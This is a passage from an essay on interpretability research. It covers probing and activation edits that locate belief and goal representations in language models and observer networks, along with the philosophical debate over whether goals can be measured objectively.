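Researchers have made similar edits in language models to look for characters' beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, either while she is watching or while she isn't. Each story comes with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which may be actually true, true according to Noor, both or neither. The researchers trained linear probes on each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers could predict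 whether it was true according to the character, with an accuracy above 80%.

They then pushed the activations h of the most informative heads along a direction θ taken from a probe:

h′ = h + α σ θ

Here σ is the usual spread of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. The direction that worked best stood for "true for the character and false in fact". The table shows how often two models chose the correct answer from two options about the character's belief, when that belief was true and when it was false. The last column counts stories the model got right in both versions.

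| Model and change | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction clearly affects the answers, while the random change doesn't. But an edit that made a model more inclined to say that characters are mistaken would also raise the false-belief scores and lower the true-belief ones. That seems to be the better explanation for DeepSeek, since the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly moved. Mistral's share rose from 31% to 58%, which is harder to explain this way. The direction found with belief questions also raised Mistral's score for predicting actions based on false beliefs from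 30% to 40%, a modest gain but the sort of transfer that a belief variable should show. Zhu and colleagues searched for good settings when choosing the strength of the push and the number of heads.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, made a prediction whose success bias could not explain. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B answers "coffee". The researchers suspected that the model first works out where in the story the drink was mentioned (here, second) and only then retrieves the drink itself.

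To test whether the activations held the drink itself or its position in the story, the researchers ran the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the activations at the last word of the prompt from this run into the run on the original story. The model should now say "tea" if those activations held the drink, and "beer", the first drink in the original story, if they held the position. "Beer" is the right answer to neither story. The model said "beer" when the activations came from any layer between 34 and 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases from layer 56 on. The model thus holds a pointer to the drink in the middle layers and the drink itself near the end.

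This experiment is the best available pattern for editing an observer. The counterpart of "beer" would be a route to wherever the blue object lies in the current maze, rather than the route that the blue-preferring agent took in its own maze. The experiment also shows that a successful intervention can reveal a simpler mechanism than the name suggests. The prompt's instructions state that a character believes a container holds whatever that character put into it, so a table of who filled what, with a way to look up entries, is enough. For stories in which one character can watch the other, Prakash and colleagues found a further lookup that starts from the sentence about who can see whom, but they couldn't determine exactly what information it retrieves.

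Neither experiment varied what the characters want, and language models learn from text full of descriptions of beliefs. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used reinforcement to train small networks on a task whose hidden state has nothing to do with minds. An agent watches a sequence of symbols, choosing about half of them itself while the rest are random. Each symbol updates the state of a hidden automaton, and the agent earns a reward only if the sequence ends in an approved state. Because the automaton is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible reward, probe for the true state, edit the activations along the decoded direction, and check whether the agent's next choice changed as the automaton's rules imply.

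In seven networks that learned to encode the state with an additional training signal, editing that state changed the choice as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random changes of equal size. In five networks trained on reward alone for one task, the edit worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes, and in two of the five it did no better than random. A probe could read the state very well in this task. The same training recipe produced some networks that used a readable state and others in which the edit had no detectable effect. The random control is weak because the networks have 128 units, and the results come from a preprint by a single researcher.

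Allchin's other main result supports the view that good performance requires the right variable. The probe failed to recover the state in 106 of 153 randomly generated automata, and the agent earned at least 85% of the best possible reward in only two of those 106. Shortcuts that work without the state exist in this setting but are rare. Mazes with obvious colours probably offer more of them than random automata.

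### Tests that observer networks still lack

Researchers have run parts of the test on observer networks. The three networks built on ToMnet's design failed the swap in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Kobayashi and colleagues steered their transformer with the subgoals, but they did so as part of a method for training better players. The edits by Doering and colleagues and by Ehrlich and colleagues redirected predictions, but Doering's network had learned preferences from labels and Ehrlich's was predicting automata, which have no goals.

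Rabinowitz and colleagues don't report editing the preference part of ToMnet's embedding and checking the resulting predictions against a planner's, and the later networks built on ToMnet don't appear to have been tested this way either. The same is true of probes trained on one set of layouts and tested on layouts where the actions reverse, of changed dynamics such as the ice, and of the inductive-bias probe with preferences as the state. All of these tests would take little computation, because ToMnet's mazes are so small that value iteration could compute the correct answer for every edit in thousands of them.

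### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Someone may object that such a test cannot find goals, because goals exist only in descriptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the physical stance, which predicts a system's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, from the intentional stance, which treats the system as a rational agent and predicts what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, since a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. Orseau and colleagues explain that a thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, heat" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. On this view, saying that an observer network has a goal variable recommends one way of describing it, and other descriptions may work equally well.

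*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that any measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Its main example is a mouse that goes to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want this piece or any cheese, now or later, or it may just want to stop being hungry. For any stated goal, a slightly more specific one fits the same behaviour. The goal may also not be inside the mouse, because a mouse that looks for something yellow ends up with cheese if its surroundings are arranged that way.

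They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks. Neither linear nor more complex probes did better than chance at identifying a classifier's task from its weights. This is weak evidence about observer networks, because the tests above compare activations within one network. Weights can differ between two networks that compute the same thing, since their units may be in a different order. The result is still a good reason not to expect a probe fitted to one observer to work on another.

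Rajcic and Søgaard mention a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, in which brain cells in mice tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice don't need to represent the goal itself. An observer might likewise track how near an agent is to finishing without encoding what it wants. The experimenter can write this rival explanation as a predictor too. It would predict well when an agent will stop, but changing the agent's supposed preference would not change the predicted route.

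The reply to the objection starts by separating the agent from its observer. Whether a scripted walker wants red may well be a matter of description. But if someone changes one small part of the observer's activations, whether its predictions for a thousand new mazes all turn towards blue is a matter of fact, whatever stance anyone takes. Descriptions that fit the ordinary layouts equally well give different predictions for the ice, and descriptions that match on every layout can still give different predictions for the edit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes its definition of an agent from Zachary Kenton and colleagues. Like the definition given earlier, it concerns what a system would do if it knew that its actions had other consequences, and an experimenter can check that.

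Dennett's followers could accept all of this, because the intentional stance is justified by how well it predicts, and predicting the effects of edits is more success of the same kind. They may add that the experimenter still supplies the word "goal", and this objection is partly right. The experimenter chose red and blue as the possible goals, but if the red object was always the only round one, the edited variable may stand for "round". Testing with a red cube and a blue ball would settle that question, but objects have many other properties, and each new layout excludes only some of them. It therefore remains uncertain what the variable stands for, but that matters less than whether one quantity controls the predicted route.
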